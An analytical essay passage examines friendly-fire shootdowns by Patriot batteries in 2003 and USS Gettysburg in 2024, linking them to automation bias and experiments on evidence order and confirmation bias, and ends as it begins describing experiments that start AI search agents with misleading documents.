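Late on 22 March 2003 (early on 23 March in Kuwait), two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base. The second, ZG710, had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at about 17,900 feet, killing the pilot and navigator. The main public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry.

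The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, was coming directly towards them. They queried the track by IFF, received no reply, and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The Board listed eight contributory factors. One was that the Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide. A Tornado descending to land met them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also found the self-defence rules too weak to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.

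The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure of a kind that the cockpit might not display. Ground crew had tested its encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, but the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query after that during the mission. The navigator checked the IFF switches at the right times, but a switch in the correct position doesn't prove that the equipment is replying. So the airmen also had a wrong belief, that their IFF was working, and nothing in the cockpit to show them otherwise.

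The battery had few other ways to identify the aircraft. All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF mode, but the battery did not have the codes loaded. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery, and they had no data link showing the wider air picture. The Board thought that a better picture would have made them more likely to recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, adds that the other Tornado's IFF was working, so knowing that the two were flying as a pair would have helped. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, points out that the battery relied on Mode 4 as its only source of identification, and Mode 4 failed.

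The unanswered IFF query added little or no evidence for the symbol, although it may have looked like confirmation. The software had already used the missing reply in making the classification, and the Board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented that classification. Repeating the query to a dead transponder would also have brought no reply. A crew that treated the symbol and the lack of a reply as separate signs of a missile would have counted the missing reply twice.

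Sources give different figures for the time available because they measure different intervals. The Ministry of Defence states that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Cove repeats that figure and adds, without citing a source, that three minutes passed between the classification and the aircraft's destruction. The one-minute figure is the relevant one for judging the crew's decision.

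During that minute, the crew may have had no evidence against the system's classification. The Board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and did not focus on recognising false alarms.

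The American investigation's public findings were narrower. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that U.S. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British Board accepted that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted the rules themselves among the causes.

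Two days later, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the jet, according to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents. The Americans in the air had mistaken the battery for an enemy missile system. No one was hurt. Ding writes that the missile destroyed the battery, whereas MIT Technology Review mentions only that the jet fired on its radar unit. Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near them. This made a lock weaker evidence of an enemy, but a lock could still be dangerous, as the Tornado's loss had just shown.

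### Two batteries and a missile that did not exist

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look at each target before the system fired. Hawley explains that batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher to ready. This should have given people time to question a classification.

On 2 April 2003, two Navy F/A-18s passed near Karbala in central Iraq on their way back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the Information Coordination Center, the headquarters for air defence, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the unit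 it was defending. The reports made operators at all three places "increasingly confident" that they were detecting the same hostile missile. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the jets.

In Hawley's account, by contrast, the tactical director at the command post said, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. Hawley considers the directive "tantamount to an order to engage", and it may be what Central Command called a launch order. If Hawley is right, the safeguard failed because nobody intended to fire yet, and with another few seconds the director might still have revised the classification.

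Central Command stated that the operators took the jet for a missile, but its summary did not explain how. Hawley also gives a different account, in which the operators had detected a false missile track created by radar interference. The Patriot's newer interceptor, which steers itself by its own seeker at the end of its flight, searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18.

According to Ding, when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could interfere and produce false ballistic-missile paths, or "ghost tracks". If this happened near Karbala, the same interference could have produced both batteries' reports, so the reports were not independent.

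The value of a second report depends on how likely it would have been if the first was false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a battery detects a real missile nine times in ten. If the second battery would produce a matching false track only once in 1,000 cases, its report has a likelihood ratio of 900 and should nearly confirm that the missile is real. If interference gives the second battery the same false track half the time, the ratio is only 1.8, but the operators would see the same two symbols as in the first case.

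The centre's agreement was even weaker evidence, since it was responding to the first battery's report. The Post does not report whether the second battery had heard about the "missile" before detecting it. If it had, its detection would have been further weakened as evidence. But the operators had little reason to suspect a shared fault. John Pike, a defence analyst, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to use so many Patriot batteries so close together and had not trained for it in peacetime.

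An Army board later decided that there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch, and it recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the finding an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to think a past situation was clearer than it was because one knows how it ended. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley doesn't describe the evidence the board had in mind, so we can't tell whether the director overlooked it, dismissed it or had no time to use it.

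### Crews trained to trust the software

In a summary of its review of Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported that the system had defended well against missiles. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so. The problem was that the system's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks, but the batteries worked among some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1.

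At that ratio, even a good classifier can be wrong most of the times it reports a missile. To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose that a missile always fits the missile criteria and never answers IFF, while one friendly aircraft in 100 fits the criteria at some point and one in 20 of those fails to answer. One friendly aircraft in 2,000 then looks like a missile. Starting from odds of 1 to 4,000, a missile classification raises the odds of a real missile only to 1 to 2, or 33%. If only one in 200 of those aircraft fails to answer, the odds become 5 to 1, or 83%. A crew therefore needs to know how often IFF fails before it can judge how strongly a missing reply suggests a missile.

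The Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in Iraq. The same problem had appeared in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that no one had fixed it. The Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even very rare failures could lead to a shootdown. Batteries were also often isolated from other air-defence systems that might have corrected them.

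As on the Vincennes, the decision to fire also depended on how bad it would be to shoot down a friendly aircraft or to hold fire against a real threat. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado thought a missile was coming at them and might have fired even if they were unsure, so we can't tell from their decision how sure they were.

The system was usually right when it fired. By Hawley's count, two of its 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. Crews could easily have learned to trust it from that record. But its success against ballistic missiles was little evidence that it could reliably identify anti-radiation missiles, the label that led to the Tornado being shot down. Ding cites a finding that operational tests had already revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the problem or added it to operator training.

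Hawley blames the Army more than the crews for the crews' excessive trust in Patriot. He writes that after the 1991 Gulf War, pride in the system's performance turned into complacency, and the Army reduced its crews' experience and training. Instructors emphasised rote drills over solving unfamiliar problems. After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane asked how a crew could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring. He had a stake in this explanation because he had warned of such problems in a 1992 working paper. But the British Board and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system.

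Automation bias is a tendency to rely on an automated system's output more than the evidence warrants. People may act on a wrong output, or miss a problem because the system didn't report it. Hawley uses the related term "automation misuse" for unwarranted trust in a system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, treats Patriot as a case about organisational policies and procedures, which is close to Hawley's view.

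Relying on a machine is not always a bias. A crew with one minute to decide, no data link and a label that had usually been right might do best to accept the label. To show automation bias, an investigator has to find information that the operators could have used and that should have changed their minds. Automation bias also differs from confirmation bias, although one can lead to the other. A crew might accept a label because it came from a computer and then explain away readings that contradict it.

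The choice of remedy depends on what the crews could have done. The Defense Science Board wanted to give operators more control through changes to software, displays and training. Hawley supported better training but doubted that people could reliably supervise such a system. Ding argues that even experienced operators would have had very little time and information to override its classifications. Hawley says the Army now teaches trainees to question the system's classifications, but that similar mistakes still occur in tests when events depart from the script.

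### Did the crews accept the label or reinterpret the evidence?

The published findings on the Patriot shootdowns mostly show crews accepting a machine's label with little time or means to test it. They don't show operators misreading later data to fit that label. The Vincennes inquiry could compare operators' reports with the altitudes recorded on the ship's tapes, but the published Patriot findings include no similar comparison. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

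The table separates three failures that could have led to the same shot.

| Failure | What a full record would show | What the 2003 findings contain |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a wrong label | No usable counter-evidence reached the crew before they fired | Strong support in the Tornado case: a dead transponder, no data link and about a minute to decide |
| Not looking for counter-evidence | The crew could have called up or requested it but did not | Training that discouraged questions, but no list of checks a crew could have made and skipped |
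| Misreading or discounting counter-evidence | The crew saw it, then reported it wrongly or explained it away | At most, the Army board's disputed claim about the F/A-18 |

The operators near Karbala grew more confident as each new report agreed with the label. This would have been the correct response if the reports had been independent, but they were related, and the operators mistakenly treated them as separate evidence. People can make that mistake without any attachment to their first judgement, so the growing confidence does not show that the operators were reading new evidence to fit the label.

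To distinguish these failures in a future accident, investigators would need a timed record of what each operator's screen showed and what the operator called up and said. Interviews alone are not enough, as the Vincennes crew's conflicting memories of altitude show.

An experiment could go further by giving a machine's label to only one of two groups of operators, then showing both groups the same later readings. If both groups report the readings equally accurately but the group given the label fires more often, the label has affected the decision without distorting what people see. If that group misreports more of the readings that contradict the label, the label has also affected perception or reporting. A third group could receive the label and more time. If most of them correct the mistake, lack of time was a large part of the problem. Experiments with Patriot officers, though not designed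 to explain these accidents, have tested part of this by changing the order of the evidence.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

A later case offers more signs that a crew had counter-evidence available. On 21 December 2024 by Greenwich time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile hit its target, but both airmen had ejected, and they survived. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, and that the Navy blacked out many of the investigation's conclusions.

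The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had responded to American air strikes that evening with drones and missiles. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the investigators wrote that the cruiser's team "believed them to be enemy anti-ship cruise missiles". Seck describes two other false beliefs. Observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, and people assumed that IFF and Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, were working properly. If both beliefs had been true, an unknown contact approaching the ships would have been much more likely to be hostile.

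The cruiser's IFF had malfunctioned, so the jets appeared as "unknown". The shift in its combat information centre had just changed, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the fault. When IFF works, a missing reply is evidence that a contact is not friendly. But when the ship's equipment cannot process replies, missiles and friendly jets look alike, so a missing reply has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The fault was in the aircraft in the Tornado case and in the ship here, but in both cases the decision-makers did not know the check had failed.

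Other equipment problems reduced what the crew could see. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar on a surveillance aircraft overhead was also faulty.

The investigators still judged the captain's decision wrong given the "totality of information available" to him, as TWZ quotes them. They found "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly, according to The Washington Times. Public accounts do not list all of these data points or show which ones the captain saw before he fired.

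Some warnings came from outside the cruiser. At 11:25 p.m., the minute the firing began, the strike group's lawyer saw "blue tracks", the marking for friendly forces, on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Someone then said over a radio circuit, "Stop shooting at us." By Seck's account, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire until almost five minutes after the first report. TWZ adds that people ignored or did not hear calls to stop. The cruiser had fired both missiles by 11:26, so the delay can't explain the first shot, but it does show that the group was slow to act on strong counter-evidence.

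*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a Station HYPO blog essay, claims that an operator on the cruiser had recognised the jet earlier from its radar emissions. The operator apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer system. The Navy's summary does not mention this. If the claim is true, at least one person read the evidence correctly and the failure was in passing it on, much as two sailors on USS Sides identified Flight 655 but did not change the decision.

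That summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that colleagues did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. It also lists too little joint training and poor cohesion in the strike group as causes. TWZ reports that the Gettysburg had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The investigators concluded that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it.

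These findings are stronger evidence of early commitment than the Patriot findings, because the crew apparently had evidence that could have corrected the label. But "low situational awareness" could describe a captain who never received that evidence, one who did not look for it, or one who saw it and dismissed it. The parts of the investigation that journalists have quoted do not show which happened.

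The airmen in the first jet also began with a wrong classification. They watched the cruiser launch its missile and thought it was aimed at a drone. When the missile turned towards them, they changed their minds and ejected. Their new evidence was much clearer than anything the cruiser's crew is known to have had before firing, and they had a strong reason to watch the missile closely.

### The losses of 2026

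Two more incidents occurred in 2026, during the war with Iran. On 1 March, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E jets. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported four days later that accounts differed on whether a Patriot battery or a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, and that neither government had explained how it happened. On 4 December, an American F-16 went down in the Middle East after what Central Command called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The Daily News' *‘Incorrect targeting’ cited in US jet crash* (2026) reported that the pilot ejected and was in good condition, and that the investigation was continuing.

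## Experiments on how people revise a first judgement

Accident investigators start from the contacts that ended in a shootdown. If crews keep their first label for 95 of every 100 contacts, usually correctly, investigators will find a persistent early label in almost every shootdown, whether or not keeping it did any harm. Experimenters can also count the contacts that didn't end in a shootdown. They know what each aircraft really is, and they can show the same evidence to two groups in different orders. However, an officer in a simulator knows that nobody will die, so experiments don't reproduce the danger of a real encounter.

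Experiments vary the order of evidence because order makes no difference under Bayes' rule. Multiplying the odds by 20 and then by 1/3 gives the same answer as doing so in the reverse order. Two people who start with the same odds and see the same readings in different orders should therefore end up equally confident. Early commitment should make evidence count for more because it came early, which psychologists call a primacy effect. They call it a recency effect when evidence counts for more because it came late.

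Moving targets are an exception, because the order of events can itself be evidence. An aircraft that leaves an airliner route after a warning is behaving differently from one that joins the route after a warning.

### Patriot officers in a simulator

In the experiments most similar to the shootdowns, Patriot air-defence officers at Fort Bliss, Texas, judged aircraft on the Army's simulators. Adelman and Bresnick (1995), in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, report that under certain conditions the order in which the officers received the same information affected both how they identified aircraft and which engagement actions they took.

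In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, a talk on this research, Adelman said that early evidence dominated when the officers could explain away the most recent information, and late evidence dominated when they could not. Features of the particular situation led experienced people to interpret the same item differently depending on when it arrived.

In an invented example, an aircraft gives a friendly reply to an IFF query and then strays from its safe corridor. An officer who sees the events in that order can attribute the straying to battle damage. A second officer, who sees the aircraft stray first, may already suspect an attacker and wonder whether the later reply is a deception. Both have read their displays correctly, but they disagree about how probable each observation would be if the aircraft were hostile, and therefore about the likelihood ratios.

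Explaining a reading away is sometimes correct. But under Bayes' rule, the order in which the officers receive the readings should not change how good an explanation seems, unless the order is itself evidence about the aircraft.

### The belief-adjustment model

Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, designed their experiments to test a model by the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn. The full version appeared in Hogarth and Einhorn's *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). In it, a person anchors on the current belief and adjusts it for each new item:

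new belief = old belief + weight × (value of the item − reference point)

For judgements of whether a claim is true, belief runs from 0 to 1, the reference point is 0, and an item's value runs from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). The weight depends on the direction of the evidence:

- for a contrary item, weight = α × old belief
- for a supporting item, weight = β × (1 − old belief)

The constants α and β lie between 0 and 1 and describe how sensitive the person is to contrary and supporting evidence, respectively. The weight of a contrary item grows with the old belief, so the same item lowers a confident person's belief more than a doubtful person's.

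Suppose someone starts at 0.5, with α and β both equal to 1, and receives one supporting item worth +0.5 and one contrary item worth −0.5.

| Order | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting, then contrary | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 |
| Contrary, then supporting | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625 |

Bayes' rule, with likelihood ratios of 3 and 1/3, gives the same beliefs as the model after the first item, but returns to 0.5 after the second in either order. In the model, the person ends up on the side that the last item supports. If both items support the claim, order makes no difference, because each item removes a fixed share of the remaining doubt.

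Early evidence can dominate in this model for two reasons. In a long series, people tire or lose interest, and α and β shrink. In the example above, the recency effect disappears if the second item gets only two-thirds of its full weight, and it turns into a primacy effect below that. The other reason is that people may wait until the end before judging. They then anchor on the first item and make a single adjustment for everything that followed, which is usually too small. If the items are complicated, however, people tend to work through them one at a time even when nobody asks them to. For a mixture of supporting and contrary evidence, the model's predictions are:

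| Evidence | A judgement after every item | One judgement at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short series, simple items | Late evidence dominates | Early evidence dominates |
| Short series, complex items | Late evidence dominates | Late evidence dominates |
| Long series (about 17 items or more) | Shifts towards early evidence | Shifts towards early evidence |

People can show a recency effect and still revise too little. The invented air-defence crew of the first section was 83% sure of "hostile" and then received three contrary readings. Suppose the crew follows Hogarth and Einhorn's model, with a weight that makes the first reading lower its confidence to 63%, as Bayes' rule requires. Each later reading then removes a quarter of the remaining confidence, which falls to 47% and then 35%, although Bayes' rule requires 36% and then 16%. This crew would still show recency in an experiment on order,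 but after three readings it is more than twice as confident in the wrong label as it should be.

### When late evidence wins

In *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996) tested 40 students on a simulator of a warship's combat information centre. As an unknown aircraft approached the ship, students checked whether it was on a commercial route and whether it answered a radio warning by identifying itself as commercial, then called it friendly or hostile. Each clue alone was right 80% of the time. When both were favourable, the aircraft was friendly in 94% of cases, and when they conflicted, it was equally likely to be friendly or hostile. Half the students always saw the route first, and the other half the radio reply.

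Over 50 rounds with feedback, the students learned many of these frequencies fairly well, but the order of the clues still affected their decisions. When an aircraft was off the route but claimed to be commercial, students called it friendly more often if they received the claim last. The opposite conflict, an aircraft on the route that did not answer, produced a difference in the same direction, but it was too small to detect reliably. The students then rated their belief about an aircraft that was off the route but claimed to be commercial, once after each clue, and their final ratings clearly shifted towards the last clue. The evidence was exactly balanced, though, which gave order the greatest chance to change the answer. *The relation between order effects and frequency learning in tactical decision making* (1998) reports three more experiments that found recency effects in both decisions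 and beliefs, including among people who used the base rates correctly.

Family physicians also showed recency in *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment* (1996). They read about a patient with a history of lung cancer, a new and passing neurological disturbance, and a normal brain scan, and estimated the probabilities of a brain tumour and of a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. They thought the attack less probable when the history of cancer came last. More experienced physicians did the same, and so did those who gave only one estimate, after reading everything. The result for single estimates fits Hogarth and Einhorn's model only if a patient's case counts as complex evidence, which seems fair.

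The model predicts that order should not matter when all the evidence points the same way and people judge it step by step. But *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues, 1993) found that the size of the recency effect depended mainly on how much two items differed in strength, whether or not they pointed in the same direction. A weak item that follows a strong one may therefore lower people's confidence even though it supports the same conclusion.

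### When early evidence wins

*The Anchoring Heuristic in Intelligence Integration* describes a simulation in which people received seven cues about an enemy threat, one at a time, and gave more weight to the first few. The paper points out that when the situation is changing, later cues should get more weight, because the oldest are the most likely to be out of date. Seven cues is a short series by Hogarth and Einhorn's standard, so fatigue is unlikely to explain the result.

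Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) review further cases of primacy. One is a 1993 experiment on probability estimates by Adelman, Bresnick and Tolcott, so the same group found effects in both directions. Another comes from the courtroom, where jurors form an early account of events from their prior beliefs and the first evidence, and their verdicts tend to agree with it. This agreement is weaker evidence of primacy than an experiment that varies the order of evidence, because a juror whose first opinion was sound would also keep it.

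The medical students in the study by Al Essa and colleagues lost accuracy in either order. Together, these experiments do not support a general law that first impressions prevail. Whether they do depends at least on how people are asked for their judgement, how complicated the evidence is, and how easily they can explain away the later items.

An experiment on vision bears more directly on the claim that a first guess can interfere with seeing. In *Interference in Visual Recognition* (1964), Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed people photographs of ordinary objects that slowly came into focus. People started at different levels of blur, but everyone stopped at the same, still imperfect focus. Those who started with the most blur recognised only about a quarter of the pictures, compared with more than half for those who started with the least.

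The first group saw everything the second group saw, plus some earlier and blurrier views, and the extra views made them worse at recognising the picture. Bruner and Potter attributed this partly to the difficulty of rejecting wrong guesses based on the blurred image. Looking at a blur for a long time may also do harm in other ways, such as by making people stop trying. Because the experiment tested recognition of unclear images, it does not show that a person with a wrong guess will misread a sharp picture or a number on a display.

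### Analysts who narrowed their reading

In all these experiments, the researchers chose what people would see, but in most real inquiries people have to find the evidence themselves. Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001), in *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload*, watched ten professional intelligence analysts, with 7 to 30 years of experience, search for evidence. They asked each analyst for a short briefing on why the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in June 1996 and what the immediate consequences were. None of the analysts specialised in the subject. They had three to four hours and a searchable collection of about 2,000 documents, nine of which the researchers had identified as especially valuable. Eight of the ten sessions were usable.

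The collection reproduced how news of an accident develops. Early reports were sensational, and some were wrong. Right after the explosion, for example, reports said that the scientific programme whose four satellites had been on board would shut down. A month later, reports said that one satellite might be rebuilt, and after seven months they said that all four would be.

The analysts usually entered a few keywords, got too many results, and added conditions until the list was manageable. They seldom started again with different words. One analyst's first search returned 725 documents. He limited the results to documents published after 1 June 1996, which left 419, and made no further keyword searches. He opened 28 documents and relied mainly on three of them. The 28 included six of the nine valuable documents. His searches did not return the other three valuable documents, so he could not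 have found them by reading the results more carefully.

Every analyst missed some of the nine valuable documents. *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload* (Patterson, Roth and Woods, 1999), the longer account of the study, compares four analysts who based their work on some of these documents with four who did not. The first four took longer, read more and made fewer inaccurate statements. The comparison can't show that reading more caused the greater accuracy, because the groups were small and careful analysts may both read more and check more. Some errors came from assumptions that are usually right but did not apply here, some from mistakes in the documents, and others from statements that were accurate when written but were overturned by later reports.

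An analyst who makes an error of the third kind may never have seen the correction, even though the error looks like a refusal to revise. Nobody had given these analysts a wrong label to defend. They narrowed their search to save time, before they had much of a theory, and this was enough to make them miss counter-evidence they could have found with a few keystrokes.

### Anaesthetists with a plausible first diagnosis

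Settling early on a diagnosis isn't always a mistake. Jenny Rudolph put 39 anaesthetists in training through a simulated emergency in which it became hard to get air into a patient's lungs. A plug of mucus was blocking the breathing tube, but the obvious diagnosis was bronchospasm, a tightening of the airways. Drugs for bronchospasm could not clear the plug. Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll describe the results in *The Dynamics of Action-Oriented Problem Solving* (2009).

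Eleven of the doctors fixed on one diagnosis and kept treating it although the treatment was not working, which is early commitment as accident investigators describe it. Seventeen others, whom Rudolph called "vagabonds", failed by moving from one possible diagnosis to the next without testing any of them properly. Two stalled near the start. The nine who did best also settled on a plausible diagnosis quickly, but they tested it and dropped it when the tests went against it.

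Rudolph and colleagues conclude that a little confirmation bias can help. A doctor has to hold a diagnosis long enough to treat it and see what happens, and one who gives it up at the first doubt learns nothing from the treatment. The comparison is somewhat circular, because doctors were placed in the best group partly for dropping a diagnosis that happened to be wrong. Even so, the 17 vagabonds are a warning against merely advising people to keep an open mind.

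### Testing what one expects

The experiment most often cited for confirmation bias is Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task, from *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960). Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers and learn whether each obeyed the rule, and they were to announce the rule once they felt sure. Many guessed something like "numbers that go up by two", tried 8, 10, 12 and similar sets, and heard "yes" every time, because the rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six students got it right at the first announcement, and 22 announced at least one wrong rule.

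A student who tried 1, 2, 3, which breaks the "up by two" rule, would have heard another "yes" and found the error at once. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987), Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha disputed the common conclusion that people should look for cases that contradict their idea. They used the term "positive test strategy" for the students' approach of testing cases where they expected a "yes". Such a test refutes the idea if the answer is "no". This could not happen in Wason's task only because the true rule was broader than the students' guesses, so every set that fitted a guess also fitted the rule.

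Positive tests, which check the cases a rule picks out, are usually the better way to find the rule's errors when the thing one is looking for is rare. In an invented example, 10 of 100 contacts are hostile, and a crew's rule of thumb picks out ten contacts, six of them hostile. Checking one of those ten has a 40% chance of revealing a mistake, while checking one of the other 90 has about a 4% chance (4 in 90). But positive tests will never reveal the four hostile contacts the rule misses, so a crew that fears a missed attack more than a false alarm has reason to check some of the other 90 as well.

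A test is therefore useful only if it could have come out differently, and a search for confirmation may or may not meet that condition. The information coordinator's second query on the Vincennes was a sensible positive test, because an F-14 might well have answered in Mode II again. The crew looked for evidence in the right place but gave the result too little weight.

### Whether a second person helps

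Adelman ran the Patriot experiments with two-person teams as well as individuals, and the teams also interpreted the same information differently depending on the order in which they received it. Working with a colleague evidently does not remove the effect, as one would expect if both people receive the evidence in the same order, because the same things would make an explanation attractive to both.

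In *Explicit Reasoning, Confirmation Bias, and Illusory Transactive Memory* (2009), Franziska Tschan, Norbert Semmer and colleagues gave 20 groups of physicians a simulated emergency patient, some of whose symptoms suggested a wrong diagnosis. Six groups found the right diagnosis on their own, eight found it with help, and six missed it. Groups did better when members reasoned aloud and addressed the whole room, but not when they considered more information.

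Often, a physician read the patient's chart but did not mention a crucial fact in it, and the others took the silence to mean that the chart held nothing important. So a second person can do harm if the rest of the team believes that someone has checked the evidence when nobody has used it.

The study also found something resembling scenario fulfillment. If the wrong diagnosis had been true, the patient's two lungs would have sounded different. Some physicians reported hearing a difference, although the simulator produced identical sounds on both sides. But every group saw the same misleading symptoms, so there was no comparison group without the wrong diagnosis in mind to show how often physicians hear a difference that isn't there.

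The Vincennes disaster led the US Navy to study its own crews. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) reports on six naval teams that each went through four ambiguous air-defence scenarios near a coast. The teams averaged 14 errors that could have led to deaths or serious political embarrassment, and they took only about half of the actions the rules of engagement required. Most errors were omissions, such as not warning an aircraft or responding when it changed course.

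Teams also confused one contact with another, forgot whether they had already warned an aircraft, and in some cases reported that a contact had turned away when it was still approaching. Hutchins and colleagues traced the errors to limits of attention and memory under a heavy workload. They did not compare teams given a wrong label with teams given none, so they can't rule out that labels contributed. But their results show that trained crews make errors like those on the Vincennes often enough in a simulator that such errors need no special explanation. The teams wrongly engaged an aircraft only twice. Hutchins and colleagues counted these as errors because one team had not established the aircraft's identity and the other had not warned it or illuminated it with radar. The aircraft were not necessarily harmless, but the missing checks might have changed the teams' minds.

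### How far the experiments bear out the incident accounts

The best-supported part of the Vincennes account is that a label changes how a crew interprets ambiguous evidence. Radio silence, a Mode III reply and a position a few miles off the centre of the air corridor were all easy to reconcile with an F-14. The Patriot officers treated similar information differently depending on what they had learned before it. The experiments with teams also make it less surprising that nobody else in the room corrected the label, and that a correct identification aboard USS Sides never reached the captain who needed it.

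Fogarty's further suggestion, that the information coordinator unconsciously turned a climb into a descent, has much less support. Bruner and Potter's blurred pictures and the faint difference in sound that the physicians listened for were both uncertain, whereas the altitude was a number on a panel. None of these experiments measured how often people given a wrong label misread plain figures. The teams that Hutchins and colleagues observed confused contacts and misreported an aircraft's direction under workload alone. That favours the simpler explanations, a range mistaken for an altitude or data from another track, although it does not prove either.

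The common finding that late evidence dominates also bears on the dispute over whether the reports of a descent mattered. Captain Rogers received evidence piece by piece and still had doubts shortly before he fired. In Hogarth and Einhorn's model, supporting evidence moves a doubtful person more than a convinced one, and the last item has the most influence. This fits General Crist's view that the last report may have been pivotal better than Admiral Crowe's view that it probably did not determine the decision. The comparison is only an analogy, since no one recorded how sure Rogers was.

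The experiments with Patriot officers explain little about the Patriot shootdowns. The crew that fired at the Tornado had a symbol, an unanswered query and about a minute, so the order of the evidence could hardly have affected their judgement. Near Karbala, the operators mistakenly counted related reports as independent, and the order of the reports had little to do with that mistake. The experiments don't supply the missing evidence that anyone in either case interpreted later data to fit the machine's label. For the USS Gettysburg, they suggest that if the captain received signs that the jets were friendly, investigators should ask whether he had a ready explanation for them, such as the belief that every friendly aircraft had already landed.

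## Experiments that give AI agents a wrong start

Researchers can easily run the same AI agent twice on the same question and change only how it starts, which gives them the comparison group that the studies of physicians and naval teams lacked. Xiao and Yu did this with 10 models, a search tool and 1,000 small collections of invented documents.

A program wrote the documents by filling templates with made-up names and dates, so no model could have learned the answers in training. Each collection held 19 to 29 documents of about 17 words each, and the program recorded which answer each document supported. An agent could search by keyword, which returned up to three titles with a few words of each text, or open one document in full. Each search or document opened used one of a fixed number of calls. Another AI model graded the final answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal to choose. Most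 comparisons cover about 200 collections per model.

### Which document comes first

One collection of documents goes with the question "Who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003?" The symposium's bulletin names Maren Morrow, whom Xiao and Yu set as the wrong answer, and a document of recollections names Ines Ashdown, the right answer. The agent's first search always returned both documents and an irrelevant one, and the experimenters changed only which of the two names came first.

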